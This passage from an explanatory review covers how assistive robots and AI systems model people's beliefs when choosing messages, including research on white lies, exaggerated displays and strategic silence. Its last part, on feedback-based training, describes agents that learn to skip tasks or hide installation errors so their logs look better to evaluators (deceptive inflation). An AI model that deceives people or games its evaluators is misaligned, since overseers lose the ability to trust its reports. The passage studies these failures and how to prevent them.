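A robot that is wrong about the world can mislead the person whether it chooses messages by reward or by KL divergence. Suppose the mug is in A and the person knows this, but the robot is sure it is in B. Telling the person that the mug is in B has a divergence of 3.86, higher than any of the messages above. The robot also calculates that this message gains 0.96 in reward, when it actually loses that much. Buehler and Weisswange avoid the problem by letting the speaker see everything. GOMA's robot has only partial information and reduces the risk by sharing only facts it is fairly certain about.

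A practical compromise would be to use the change of plan to find the two or three most promising messages and then estimate the reward only for those. In the plate example, the second step would remove the useless message. None of the systems described here does this.

### What an interruption costs

The message penalties of 1.5 in the maze and 0.6 in the kitchen are both arbitrary. The mug table shows that a wrong penalty can do as much damage as a wrong belief estimate, since speaking at once is the best of the three rules when the penalty is 0.1 and the worst when it is 0.6.

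In practice, how disruptive a message is also varies a great deal from moment to moment. According to figures collected in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026), programmers take 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption when fixing a bug and 30 to 60 minutes when working on architecture or security. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) notes that unrequested help is generally more disruptive the busier the person is, and that interruptions do least harm at natural breakpoints. They may also do less harm when the person is already waiting for something. Buehler and Weisswange's formula can account for this because the cost c(s, m) may depend on the state, although their example keeps it constant. A robot could then hold back a remark about the mug while the person is pouring boiling water and make it once they have put the kettle down.

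A useless message wastes a few seconds and may also make the person less likely to read the next one, judging by the people who stopped listening to the talkative assistant. To account for this effect, the robot would have to include the person's attention in the state it plans over.

An alternative is to limit interruptions over the whole task. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives an agent an interruption budget for each task and examines how the agent uses it, counting the burden of messages as well as their number. A robot with a budget of three messages doesn't need to measure interruptions and progress toward finding a mug on the same scale. It only needs to rank its messages and judge whether to save one for later.

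The same trade-off applies when the machine is the one that lacks information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, let a language-model agent ask a question only if

expected value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now > cost of asking.

Suppose a robot can't tell whether the user wants a mug or a plate. If the right choice is worth 1, the robot's best guess is worth 0.5 on average, and a clear answer raises this to 1. The question is worth asking if asking lowers the payoff by less than 0.5. If the right choice were worth 10, the question would be worth 5, even though the robot is no less certain. A robot that asks whenever its confidence falls below a threshold ignores this difference. Dong and colleagues tested their method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, and it matched or beat the best hand-tuned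 alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

Asking about a belief is less often worthwhile. "Do you know where your mug is?" interrupts the person about as much as "Your mug is in A", and telling them makes the question unnecessary.

### Waiting until the person is stuck

A robot can avoid setting a numerical penalty by speaking only when a false belief gets in the way. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests this in simulated homes. In one scenario, David is wrong about where the apple is. The robot is supposed to wait until this prevents him from finding it, then bring it to him from the refrigerator.

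Existing models stayed silent almost all the time. GPT-5.4 correctly did nothing in 99.5% of the episodes that needed no help, but it stepped in at the right time in only 10.6% of those that needed it, and 3.8% of its episodes ended with the task completed. One of the video models never intervened but still scored 50% on the main measure of intervention, which averages the success rates for the two kinds of episode. Stronger models have appeared since and may do better.

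The researchers' own system, MindClaw, keeps one table of where things are and another of where each person thinks they are. It intervened at the right time in 35.7% of the episodes that called for it and completed the task in 14.4%. Without the table of beliefs, it completed none. This is good evidence that an explicit record of beliefs can matter for how a system acts, at least in a system designed around one, but most people who needed help still didn't get it.

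A message sent only after the person gets stuck can also come too late. Once they have opened cupboard B and found no mug, the message is useless in a kitchen with two cupboards, but it would still save a long search in a kitchen with twenty. The reward calculation handles both cases without a separate rule, because it compares what the person would do next with and without the message.

### Useful falsehoods

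A criterion based only on the task does not account for honesty. Buehler and Weisswange acknowledge that their speaker could tell "white lies" if designers allowed it, since a false statement may improve the person's behaviour more efficiently than a true one. The speaker in their example can only tell the truth, and they warn that lying could damage trust and is ethically controversial.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, simulated what happens without this restriction. A listener chooses among three objects, each worth the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. The speaker knows all the values and may send one message about one feature, such as "circles are worth 2". If circles are really worth 1 but the best object available is a circle, exaggerating makes the listener more likely to pick it. The researchers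 compared three speakers over all 84 possible sets of three objects:

| What the speaker maximises | True messages | Listener's reward now | Average reward across all sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the listener's belief | 100% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Chance of the single best choice | 33% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| Listener's expected reward | 36% | 1.28 | 0.52 |

The last speaker uses the same calculation as the robot with the mug. The listener gets more than twice as much immediate reward with this speaker as with the truthful one, but nearly two thirds of its messages are false. The listener then does slightly worse when applying what they heard to other choices.

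Part of the problem is how far ahead the speaker looks. In a further simulation, when the reward-maximising speaker considered a wider range of choices that the listener might face, it became more truthful and its messages helped more across the whole range. Similarly, a household robot that considers only which cupboard the person will open next has more to gain from saying something false than one that expects the person to use the kitchen again tomorrow.

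People seem to balance accuracy against reward when choosing messages. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, had participants play a similar signalling game. When a true message and a useful one conflicted, participants gave up some accuracy and some reward.

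## Choosing messages that make the person's belief accurate

To choose messages by their effect on the task, a robot has to know what the task is. If it can't tell whether the person has come for a mug, a plate or a glass of water, it can't work out which facts will help. It could instead try to make the person's beliefs accurate and leave the decisions to them. *Assisted Perception* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2020) introduced a method for this called assistive state estimation.

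### Matching the two beliefs

At each step, the assistant works out its own belief about the state of the world. It then shows the user whichever observation minimises

KL(assistant's belief ‖ predicted user belief after the observation).

GOMA uses KL divergence to compare two plans, while this formula compares two beliefs about the world. If the assistant is certain of the state, the formula reduces to

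−log(probability the user gives to the true state).

This is 0 when the user is certain of the truth, 0.69 when they give it a probability of 0.5, and 2.30 when they give it 0.1. It has no upper limit, so confident mistakes count the most.

An observation can be a sentence, a row of pixels or an altered camera image. The formula contains no goal or reward, so the assistant doesn't need to know what the user is trying to do. The formula also has no penalty for communicating. The assistant shows something at every step, so the method determines what to show but not whether to interrupt.

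### Learning how a person misreads

To predict the user's belief, the assistant needs a model of how this user interprets observations. They might ignore some of them, treat an old picture as current, or underestimate an angle. Reddy and colleagues describe such habits with adjustable parameters θ, which can be a single number or all the weights of a neural network. They fit θ to the user's past actions by maximum likelihood:

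1. The user does a task while the software records what it showed them and what they did.
2. Afterwards, the user says what they were trying to do.
3. The software works out a near-optimal policy π for that task, which gives the probability of each action for someone who knows the true state.
4. For each candidate θ, it reconstructs the beliefs b that the user would have held and calculates the probability of each recorded action:

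   p(action | θ) = Σ π(action | state) × b(state | θ),

   where Σ adds up the possible states.
5. It keeps the θ under which the recorded actions were most probable.

This is inverse planning applied to the user's way of forming beliefs. The assistant needs to know the task only for the training examples.

The formula in step 4 averages over what the user would do in each state, whereas softmax choice averages the values first. With tau at 4, someone who gives cupboard A a probability of 0.1 steps toward B with probability 0.89 under this formula and 0.96 under softmax choice. A larger difference is that a user modelled with this formula never acts just to find something out. If a person opens a cupboard only to check what is inside, the software has to account for the action in some other way.

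Maximum likelihood also keeps only the best-fitting θ, so the assistant has a single prediction of the user's belief and no measure of its uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues keep a range of possibilities in their model of faulty memory. Their simulated user's memories of past observations can change over time, and the user forms a new belief from what they now remember. The software tracks several possible levels of forgetfulness and, for each level, several versions of what the user might remember, and it reweights both after every action.

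They tested this in a T-shaped maze, where the user sees an object at the start and has to remember it to choose the correct arm. The software worked out how forgetful the user was from fewer than 100 steps. An assistant could use this estimate to give a mildly forgetful user a reminder and a very forgetful one direct advice. All the users were simulated and forgot in the way the software assumed.

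### Twelve people, four tasks

Reddy and colleagues tested their method on 12 people, who each did all four tasks. They built the user's limitation into the model for the digit images and the driving game, but the software had to learn it for navigation and the lunar lander. In the table, a larger F means a larger difference relative to the variation in the data.

| Task | What the assistant chose | Result | Statistics | Order of conditions |
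|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit images | Which row of pixels to reveal next | 74.2% correct, compared with 71.7% for random rows | F(1, 5452) = 7.97, p < 0.01 | Mixed together |
| Delayed driving | A predicted picture in place of a frozen one | Higher driving score | F(1, 11) = 41.01, p < 0.001 | Balanced |
| Navigation | Which nearby object to name | Faster progress to the goal | F(1, 11) = 18.02, p < 0.01 | Assisted rounds last |
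| Lunar lander | The angle of a tilt indicator | Less tilt | F(1, 11) = 6.30, p < 0.05 | Assisted rounds last |

In the digit task, people guessed a handwritten digit as its 28 rows appeared one at a time. The assistant tended to show rows near the middle with a lot of ink first. This order was far better than top to bottom but only 2.5 percentage points better than random, so most of the benefit seems to come from not starting at the top.

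In the driving game, the picture froze for a quarter of a second at a time. Players could tell that it was delayed but still steered as if it were current. The assistant filled the gaps with generated pictures of where the car probably was. On a seven-point scale, players' agreement that they could keep the car on the road rose from 1.67 to 3.75.

In the navigation task, players had a map of a small grid and had to work out where they were on it from messages that each named one object in front of them. The researchers had left a third of the 78 objects off the players' maps without telling the assistant. A version of the assistant that did no learning often named objects that players couldn't find on their maps, and players did not rate it significantly better than no assistance. The learning version learned that players ignored these objects and switched to landmarks that were on the map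 and appeared in only one place. A single player's data was too noisy to learn from, so the researchers pooled data across players. The result therefore doesn't show that the method can learn an individual's habits.

The lunar lander assistant did learn individual habits. Players tend to land the craft at an unsafe angle, and the software inferred that they perceived less tilt than the indicator showed. It therefore made the indicator show more tilt than the craft had, by an amount that varied between players.

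In the navigation and lander tasks, the assistant learned from the unassisted rounds, so those had to come first, and practice may explain part of the improvement. Reddy and colleagues point out that performance stayed fairly level during those rounds and improved sharply once assistance began. Practice is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, but 12 people are too few to rule it out.

The study also can't show that the players' beliefs became more accurate, because it didn't measure them. The lander model assumes that a player who perceives the tilt correctly will fire the correct thruster at once. It would therefore treat a player with slow reactions as someone who misjudges angles, and an exaggerated indicator might help that player too.

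The researchers measured beliefs in a simulated house, where a blind user heard the name of one nearby object at a time. When the assistant chose which objects to name, the user reached the goal every time, compared with 73% of the time without its help, and the typical probability they gave to their true position rose from about 18% to 49%. In this test, the assistant knew exactly how the user formed beliefs.

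### The mug and the spoon

In all four tasks, the assistant tried to correct beliefs about things that mattered for the task, but a kitchen also contains many facts that don't matter at the moment. After the person steps toward cupboard B, the robot estimates that they give the mug's true place a probability of 0.25, which makes the divergence 1.37. Suppose someone has also moved a spoon, and the person gives its true place a probability of only 0.1 but doesn't need a spoon.

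| Message | Divergence it removes | Task reward it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Where the mug is | 1.37 | 0.77 |
| Where the spoon is | 2.30 | 0 |

A robot that maximises task reward would mention the mug and ignore the spoon, but one that matches beliefs would mention the spoon first, while the person walks to the wrong cupboard. It would still mention the spoon first if it calculated the divergence for each of the three candidate beliefs and averaged the results, instead of using the average estimate of 0.25. The mug would then score 1.71, which is still less than the spoon. In a real kitchen, the person will nearly always be even more wrong about some forgotten object.

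With these beliefs, the reward calculation also favours the spoon once the chance that the person will want it next, rather than the mug, exceeds about 45%. Belief matching is therefore reasonable when the robot has no idea what the person will do, but it wastes useful information when the person is plainly making coffee.

*Fix the Mind, Not the Move* (Hiranaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem for beliefs about how a task works. If a novice cook puts a raw egg in the microwave, telling them to use a pot prevents one accident, while explaining that pressure builds up inside a sealed shell also helps them avoid bursting a potato later. The paper's system, SENSEI, compares a person's plan with an expert's, finds the piece of knowledge that would explain the difference, and corrects it. Hiranaka and colleagues acknowledge that correcting the most mistakes does not necessarily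 improve behaviour the most, because some mistakes matter more than others. They propose that future work weight each mistake by its effect on behaviour.

Twenty people tested SENSEI by playing a cooking game without two key pieces of information, such as how to open a locked door. SENSEI found and corrected 89.5% of these gaps. The overlap between the players' actions and the expert's rose from 0.736 to 0.844 on the second attempt, but no comparison group tried again without tips, so practice may explain some of the rise. Players received an average of 1.90 tips with new information and 1.64 with information they already had. They still rated the system's helpfulness at 4.27 out of 5, whereas the people who tested GOMA stopped listening to an assistant that shared random facts. Players may have tolerated SENSEI's redundant tips because they came between attempts, when there was nothing to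 interrupt.

### Showing more tilt than there is

The lander's indicator showed a false angle so that players would believe the true one. Reddy and colleagues describe their idea as a way to "trick" people into the right estimate. The argument in favour is that players who saw the true angle seem to have come away with a false belief, and a pilot needs an accurate belief about the craft more than an accurate indicator. Hearing aids similarly make sounds louder than they are, and people don't consider that dishonest.

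The argument against this approach is that the display produces an accurate belief only in someone who misreads it in the expected way. Suppose a player perceives half the tilt shown, so the assistant displays 20 degrees when the craft is at 10. If the player learns to read the indicator accurately, they will believe the tilt is 20 degrees and overcorrect until the assistant refits its model. A second pilot who reads the same indicator accurately would be wrong from the start. Reddy and colleagues report that users who adapt tend to do better, but each player made only ten assisted flights of about ten seconds each.

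Altered displays can also give people a false belief about the display itself. With assistance, players in the driving game agreed less strongly that they could tell the picture was sometimes delayed (4.25, down from 6.83). They probably had a better idea of where the car was but a worse idea of how old their information was. If something unexpected appeared on the road during a freeze, the generated picture would leave it out, and the driver would have less reason to be cautious. The criterion doesn't penalize this because its "state of the world" includes the car but not the reliability of the picture.

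One way to rule out the false angle is to let the assistant choose only among true observations. The digit and navigation assistants already work this way, since every row of pixels and every named object is real. A weaker rule would allow distortion if the user is told about it. Reddy and colleagues mention the warning on car mirrors that objects may be closer than they appear, which corrects the driver's belief without changing the reflection. A lander display could similarly show the true angle as a number beside the exaggerated needle. The study didn't test whether the exaggeration would still help users who could see the true angle.

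The same problem arises with words. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 60% chance that a pan is hot, and it has learned that its user takes "probably hot" to mean 30% and "definitely hot" to mean 60%. Belief matching would make the robot say "definitely hot". The user would then have the right belief about the pan because the robot overstated its certainty.

### Silence about the wrong goal

A reward-maximising machine that says only true things can still deliberately leave someone with a false belief. In Buehler and Weisswange's maze with the door, the person is wrong about which of two places is the goal and has no idea whether the door is open, when in fact it is closed. If the speaker told her the true goal straight away, she would sensibly check the door on the short route, which would leave her worse off. The speaker therefore says nothing about the goal for now. A belief-matching speaker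 would tell her the goal at once, because a confident mistake about the goal has a larger divergence than an even guess about the door.

Staying silent saves the person a detour without telling her anything untrue. But the speaker is withholding a fact because of what she would do with it, which is different from not mentioning the mug to someone who wants a plate. The speaker is also relying on its model of her being right. If she already knows that the door is closed, telling her the truth would have done no harm, and the silence only leaves her heading for the wrong place. She may also take the silence as confirmation.

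A designer could allow silence about facts that make no difference but forbid silence meant to prevent a worse choice that the truth would cause. The speaker would then have to mention both the goal and the door, which carries a penalty of 3 in the maze. Buehler and Weisswange suggest mentioning only the closed door, which carries a smaller penalty. If the person asks herself why the speaker mentioned it, she can infer that the door matters and that the goal must therefore be the other one. This leaves more room for misunderstanding, because she has to reason about the speaker's motives and the speaker has to anticipate that.

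### White lies

A speaker that maximises only task reward has a reason to tell any lie that increases that reward, even if its training never rewarded it for misleading an evaluator. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that lies to its user to get them to eat healthily.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people online about such lies. The participants imagined two teammates searching a building for victims after an earthquake. Some judged a person's behaviour toward a human teammate, others a robot's behaviour toward a person, and the rest a person's behaviour toward a robot.

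In one scenario, the speaker falsely reports that an area is already clear so that the teammate will search elsewhere. Participants were split between approving and disapproving of this lie, and it made little difference who was lying to whom. In another scenario, rubble in several places forces the speaker to take a roundabout route. Explaining this truthfully means listing every blockage, so the speaker claims that a single door is blocked. Participants were more willing to accept this lie, and about 60% approved when the teammate was a robot. When they learned that the teammate would probably find out, approval dropped unless the teammate was a robot.

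The case for white lies is that they can be quick and effective when time is short and lives are at stake. But if the speaker is hurt or delayed after giving the false report, a victim may be lying in an area that the teammate has crossed off. The lie helps only while the speaker's plan works, and the teammate goes on believing it after the plan fails.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare the problem with medicine, where doctors have sometimes hidden bad news or prescribed placebos for the patient's benefit. Support for such deception has declined, and a patient who doesn't know the truth can't properly consent. Placebos also depend on patients' trust in their doctors, which is likely to erode as the deception becomes widely known. A robot has the same problem, because its messages are useful only if people believe them. The survey can't settle the question, since people were judging imagined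 lies, and those who approve of lying to a robot may not accept lies from one.

It is also hard to say exactly where lying begins. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021) describes a robot that solves a maths problem with a complex formula but explains the answer with a diagram, which reaches the same truth by a different method. In a similar case in the survey, the speaker gave a true explanation that they hadn't used in planning, and only 15% of those judging a human pair objected. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* contrasts the diagram with a robot that breaks a cup, buys a new one and says it replaced the old one because it was dirty.

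The simplest safeguard is to allow only statements that are true according to the machine's own model of the world. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) imposes this rule on explanations and notes that a planner without it could deceive people. The table compares it with three other rules:

| Rule | Exaggerated tilt | Silence about the goal | White lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show and say only what the machine believes to be true | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
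| Bring the person's belief as close to the truth as possible | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden if the person takes statements at face value |
| Never hide a fact because the person would act worse on it | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden if it hides such a fact |
| Do only what the person knows about and has agreed to | Allowed if labelled | Allowed if agreed | Possible, but hard to keep effective |

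The first and third rules together exclude all three practices. Following them would somewhat reduce performance in the lander game and require some extra messages in the maze. The fourth rule addresses a problem that the others don't. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) warns of harm when people think they are using a simple tool and don't realise it is modelling their minds. Someone who doesn't know that a display adapts to them can't allow for that.

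### What people think the machine knows

People also have beliefs about the machine, such as what it knows and what it will do next. The machine can correct these in the same way, but it has to identify them first. Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, tried to infer them from how people moved. Participants steered a character past a virtual robot that stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed spot or chased the character. The researchers knew what each participant believed because they had explained the robot's behaviour beforehand and checked that participants understood it.

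Using the movements of 92 people, the software identified the right behaviour 45.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It mostly confused the stationary robot with the one heading for a fixed spot, and the random robot with the chasing one. A person's path is therefore a better indicator of whether they think it is safe to pass close to the robot than of exactly what they expect it to do.

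*Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (Persiani and Hellström, 2025) applies belief matching to a robot's plans. Suppose a user considers three plans equally likely, and all three pass through the central corridor. If the robot says it will go to the corridor, the user learns nothing. If only the true plan includes picking up a red circle, saying it will pick up the circle reduces the divergence from 1.10 to 0. A false statement about the plan scores minus infinity, because a user who believed it would rule out the true plan. The criterion therefore excludes lies without a separate rule, as long as the modeled user takes statements literally.

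Ten people read announcements from a simulated warehouse robot and guessed which of three goals it had. When the robot announced the most informative actions first, they were right 85% of the time after reading roughly a fifth of the plan, or about two actions. To reach the same accuracy, they needed half the plan when the robot described it backwards and nearly all of it when the robot started from the beginning. Both differences from the informative order were statistically significant (p = 0.04 and p = 0.0014). The informative order usually began with what the robot would pick up and where it would leave, so a designer could get much of the benefit by having the robot state its goal first.

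A person's false belief about what a machine knows matters most when the person is teaching it. In *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026), people taught a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins. For example, red cards might go in bin 1, blue cards in bin 2 and green cards in either. A teacher with this rule in mind tends to keep placing red and blue cards. The rule soon looks obvious to the teacher, but the learner may still think the rule depends on the cards' shapes.

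The learner compares the teacher's choices with several models of how a biased or unbiased teacher would behave. It uses this comparison to estimate what the teacher thinks the learner knows. If that estimate differs enough from what the learner actually knows, the learner tells the teacher what they seem to be teaching and names another possibility it hasn't ruled out. Otherwise, it only comments on its own uncertainty.

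Callaghan and colleagues analysed data from 30 people, who each taught this learner and two simpler ones. The simpler learners could only comment on their own uncertainty. One added a second comment when the full model would have corrected the teacher, and the other did so at random. The researchers scored each card by how much information it gave the learner, relative to the best card available.

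| Feedback before the card | Difference between the three learners | Which learners got more informative cards |
|---|---|---|
| One statement | F(2, 58) = 7.16, p < 0.002 | Both learners that timed their comments with the model, compared with random timing |
| Two statements | F(2, 58) = 7.89, p < 0.001 | The full learner, compared with both simpler ones |

Both the timing and the content of the correction therefore seem to help. Teachers also rated the full learner's feedback as more useful (3.62, versus 3.14 for each of the others). But they weren't more confident that they understood what it knew, and the sessions weren't significantly shorter. Many participants said they couldn't tell the learners apart.

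Trying to end the lesson too early is the most direct sign that a teacher overestimates the learner. Teachers did this less often with the full learner, but the difference was not significant at the usual level (p < 0.10). The study is good evidence that people teach better when a machine shows them what it has not yet learned, but only weak evidence that this information changes what they believe about the machine.

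## Learning from feedback given under a mistaken belief

A person who teaches a machine by rating its behaviour can also be wrong about what the machine did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case from 2017, in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching videos sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it. They gave these attempts good ratings, which rewarded the wrong behaviour.

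The evaluators wanted the hand to grasp the ball and gave a good rating because they mistakenly thought it had. Software that modeled what they thought they had seen could have treated the rating as approval of grasping.

### What ordinary training maximises

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chat assistants, an evaluator compares pairs of episodes of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one in each pair. The software estimates the total reward, or return, of each episode that would explain these choices, then trains the agent to get a high return. The standard method assumes the evaluator saw everything the agent did.

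Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, drop this assumption. Their evaluator sees only an observation o, such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s | o), which is the probability of each complete episode s given that observation. If G(s) is the true return of an episode, the evaluator thinks the behaviour was worth

V(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s),

where Σ adds up the possible episodes. The evaluator picks between two observations by softmax choice, with V as the value of each. With enough comparisons, these choices reveal V up to a constant. Ordinary software then assigns V(o) to the episode that really produced o, although the evaluator was judging the episodes they imagined. As a result, it trains the agent to maximise the average of V, which is how good the behaviour looks, instead of the average of G. Lang and colleagues show that the same problem affects direct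 preference optimisation, a popular variant that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model.

The problem would disappear if the evaluator knew exactly how the agent tends to behave and reasoned perfectly about the consequences, but such an evaluator would not need any log to judge the agent.

### Two ways to look better

An evaluator overestimates an episode when V is higher than G and underestimates it when V is lower. Lang and colleagues average each kind of error over everything a policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) does, then compare the policy with the truly best one.

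A policy shows deceptive inflation if it increases the average overestimation and looks better to the evaluator than the best policy does. It shows overjustification if it reduces the average underestimation but is truly worse than the best policy. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who has an hour a week with an advisor. If the student spends the whole hour going through last week's work, the advisor gets an accurate picture of it, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

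Neither definition requires an intention to mislead. Lang and colleagues prove that if ordinary training prefers a worse policy to the best one, that policy must show at least one of the two failures. (The proof assumes that the same episode always produces the same observation.) The reason is short. For any policy,

how good it looks − how good it is = average overestimation − average underestimation.

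The policy that training selects looks better than the best policy but is worse, so the difference between its apparent value and its true value is larger. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the selected policy must produce more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

### How to read an empty log

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent has installed Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. The NumPy installer reports only errors by default, so an evaluator who finds nothing about NumPy in the log can't tell whether the agent installed it without errors or skipped it. The agent can also use a verbose setting, which shows in the log that the installation worked but adds a lot of text that the evaluator would rather not see.

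A successful installation is worth 5, or 4 with the verbose text, a failed one −1, and skipping it 0. Suppose that an attempt succeeds half the time. A trusting evaluator who sees no mention of NumPy gives a probability of 0.9 to a quiet success, and a suspicious one gives it 0.1. To them, the empty log is worth 4.5 and 0.5 respectively. The average values are:

| What the agent does | True value | As the trusting evaluator sees it | As the suspicious evaluator sees it |
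|---|---|---|---|
| Skips NumPy | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs it quietly | 2.0 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Installs it with a verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The agent therefore learns to skip the job when the trusting evaluator gives the feedback, and to clutter the log when the suspicious one does. What it learns changes at a probability of 0.3, where the empty log also looks worth 1.5.

Installing NumPy quietly is actually the best choice, but ordinary training doesn't select it at any level of trust, because skipping the installation always produces the same empty log with no risk of a visible failure. More trust makes skipping more attractive.

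Skipping the job is a clear case of deceptive inflation under the trusting evaluator. It also meets Lang and colleagues' definition of overjustification, because the evaluator slightly underestimates quiet successes and an agent that skips the job never has any. The term is a poor fit here, since an agent that skips the job is not doing anything to justify its behavior to the evaluator.

In the other example, the agent can install CUDA, software for running calculations on graphics cards, and can hide any error message by discarding it. Success is worth 10, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. If half of the attempts succeed, ordinary training teaches the agent to hide its errors unless the evaluator thinks there is more than a 5/6 chance that silence means a hidden failure.

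An evaluator's suspicion can also lead the agent to the wrong choice. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, the agent should not try at all. But an evaluator who assigns a probability of 0.9 to a hidden failure will value the empty log at −5.4. A visible attempt looks better, at −3.5 on average, so the agent makes an attempt that will probably fail, in full view, to show that it isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues show that whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion leads ordinary training to the right choice.

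### Putting the belief into the choice model

The repair is to tell the software what the evaluator believes. Lang and colleagues write these beliefs as a matrix B, with a row for each observation and a column for each complete episode. The evaluator's values are then

V = B × G,

and the software looks for a return G that explains the choices after this multiplication.

For NumPy, this recovers the right answer from either evaluator, whereas an ordinary agent would have learned a different bad habit from each. The software can infer that skipping is worth 0 from episodes the evaluator sees clearly, such as logged failures with and without Python. The trusting evaluator values the empty log at 4.5, which must be 0.9 times the value of a quiet success, so a quiet success is worth 5. The suspicious evaluator values the same log at 0.5, which must be 0.1 times that value, so the answer is again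 5.

The CUDA example is harder. When the installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors. The evaluator's judgement therefore determines only a weighted average of the values they place on the two kinds of success. If the evaluator thinks the two are equally likely, adding 100 to one value and subtracting 100 from the other would change none of their choices. The software could infer that the evaluator places a high value on successes in which the agent was ready to hide errors, and the agent would keep hiding them.

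Lang and colleagues call this leftover freedom the ambiguity. It consists of all changes to the return that B maps to zero and that could come from a reward on individual states:

ambiguity = ker B ∩ im Γ.

ker B is the set of changes to the returns that B maps to zero, and im Γ is the set of returns that can result from adding up rewards for the states visited. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't reduce the ambiguity in the returns. Lang and colleagues also construct a case where some of the returns that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ordinary training does.

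They tested the repair with a simulated evaluator on four versions of the two examples. The software received the correct B and the exact probability of every choice.

| Task | Chance of success | Evaluator's reading of an empty log | Ordinary learner | Belief-aware learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | Hidden failure, 0.5 | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA | 10% | Hidden failure, 0.9 | Tries openly | Doesn't try (best) |
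| NumPy | 50% | Quiet success, 0.9 | Skips it | Installs quietly (best) |
| NumPy | 50% | Quiet success, 0.1 | Verbose log | Installs quietly (best) |

The belief-aware learner found the best policy in three of the four cases, and the ordinary learner in none. However, the theory predicts that ambiguity remains in both CUDA cases, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second to luck. Only the two NumPy results show the method working for the intended reason. They test the mathematics more than they provide evidence about people, because the evaluator was a formula and the software was given the evaluator's exact beliefs.

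In practice, any B will be somewhat wrong. If there is no ambiguity, Lang and colleagues prove that a small enough error in B causes only a limited error in the inferred return:

error in G ≤ ρ × size of G × Q,

where ρ bounds the error in B, and Q depends on B and grows as B comes closer to leaving an ambiguity.

The factor Q can matter a great deal. If the agent assumes that the trusting evaluator's probability is 0.8 instead of 0.9, it values a quiet success at 5.6 instead of 5 and still installs NumPy quietly. If it makes an equally large error about the suspicious evaluator, assuming 0.2 instead of 0.1, it values a quiet success at only 2.5. Installing quietly then seems worth 0.75 on average, so the agent goes back to cluttering the log.

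Beliefs can also change during training. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) uses a much simpler correction for an automatic evaluator, based on how often the evaluator wrongly passes or fails an attempt. According to the paper, these error rates may shift as the agent improves and reaches new situations. A human evaluator's B could also shift, because someone who has discovered one hidden failure will interpret the next empty log differently.

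A belief tracker could supply part of B for a household robot. If the robot already estimates what the person saw while it tidied the kitchen, it can also estimate what they are praising when they say it did a good job. None of the systems described here combines belief tracking with learning from feedback.

### Beliefs as strengths of features

Writing out B for a realistic task would mean specifying a probability for every complete episode given every possible observation. People don't think in this way, and Lang and Forré propose a more compact format. They describe each episode by its features, which are properties that the evaluator cares about, and give each feature a strength. The evaluator's belief is then a list of the strengths they think are present:

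true return = Σ actual strength × value of the feature

evaluator's judgement = Σ believed strength × value of the feature.

The values are the same in both lines. Software that has the believed strengths can therefore infer the values from the judgements and apply those values to the actual strengths.

In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a child called Alice rates four stories:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
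|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Her ratings of stories 2 and 4 together show that she values non-linear storytelling at 2 and moral lessons at −1. Her rating of story 1 then gives −2 for rule-breaking, and her rating of story 3 gives 1 for scariness. These four ratings are enough to predict her rating of any story made from these features.

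A belief model is complete if the evaluator's judgements leave no ambiguity about the return. Without story 3, the model would be incomplete, because the designer could not tell what Alice thinks of scariness. Prior knowledge can fill such a gap. If the designer knew that children like scariness exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, the other three stories would be enough.

Completeness doesn't require the evaluator to be right about everything. Suppose someone judging computer programs misses a security hole in one of them. If they don't notice a hole in any of the other programs either, their ratings carry no information about how much they dislike holes, and software that learns from those ratings could end up rewarding holes. Adding one program in which they notice a hole fixes this, even though they still misjudge the first program, as long as the software knows which hole they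 missed. Evaluators should therefore see at least one example of every kind of problem they can recognise.

### A stand-in for the evaluator's belief

Nobody has a list of the features that a real evaluator uses, so Lang and Forré look for a substitute for the true belief model. One belief model covers another if it can reproduce both the true returns and the evaluator's judgements, whatever the evaluator values. If a model covers the true one and is complete, the software can use it to infer the correct return without knowing the true model.

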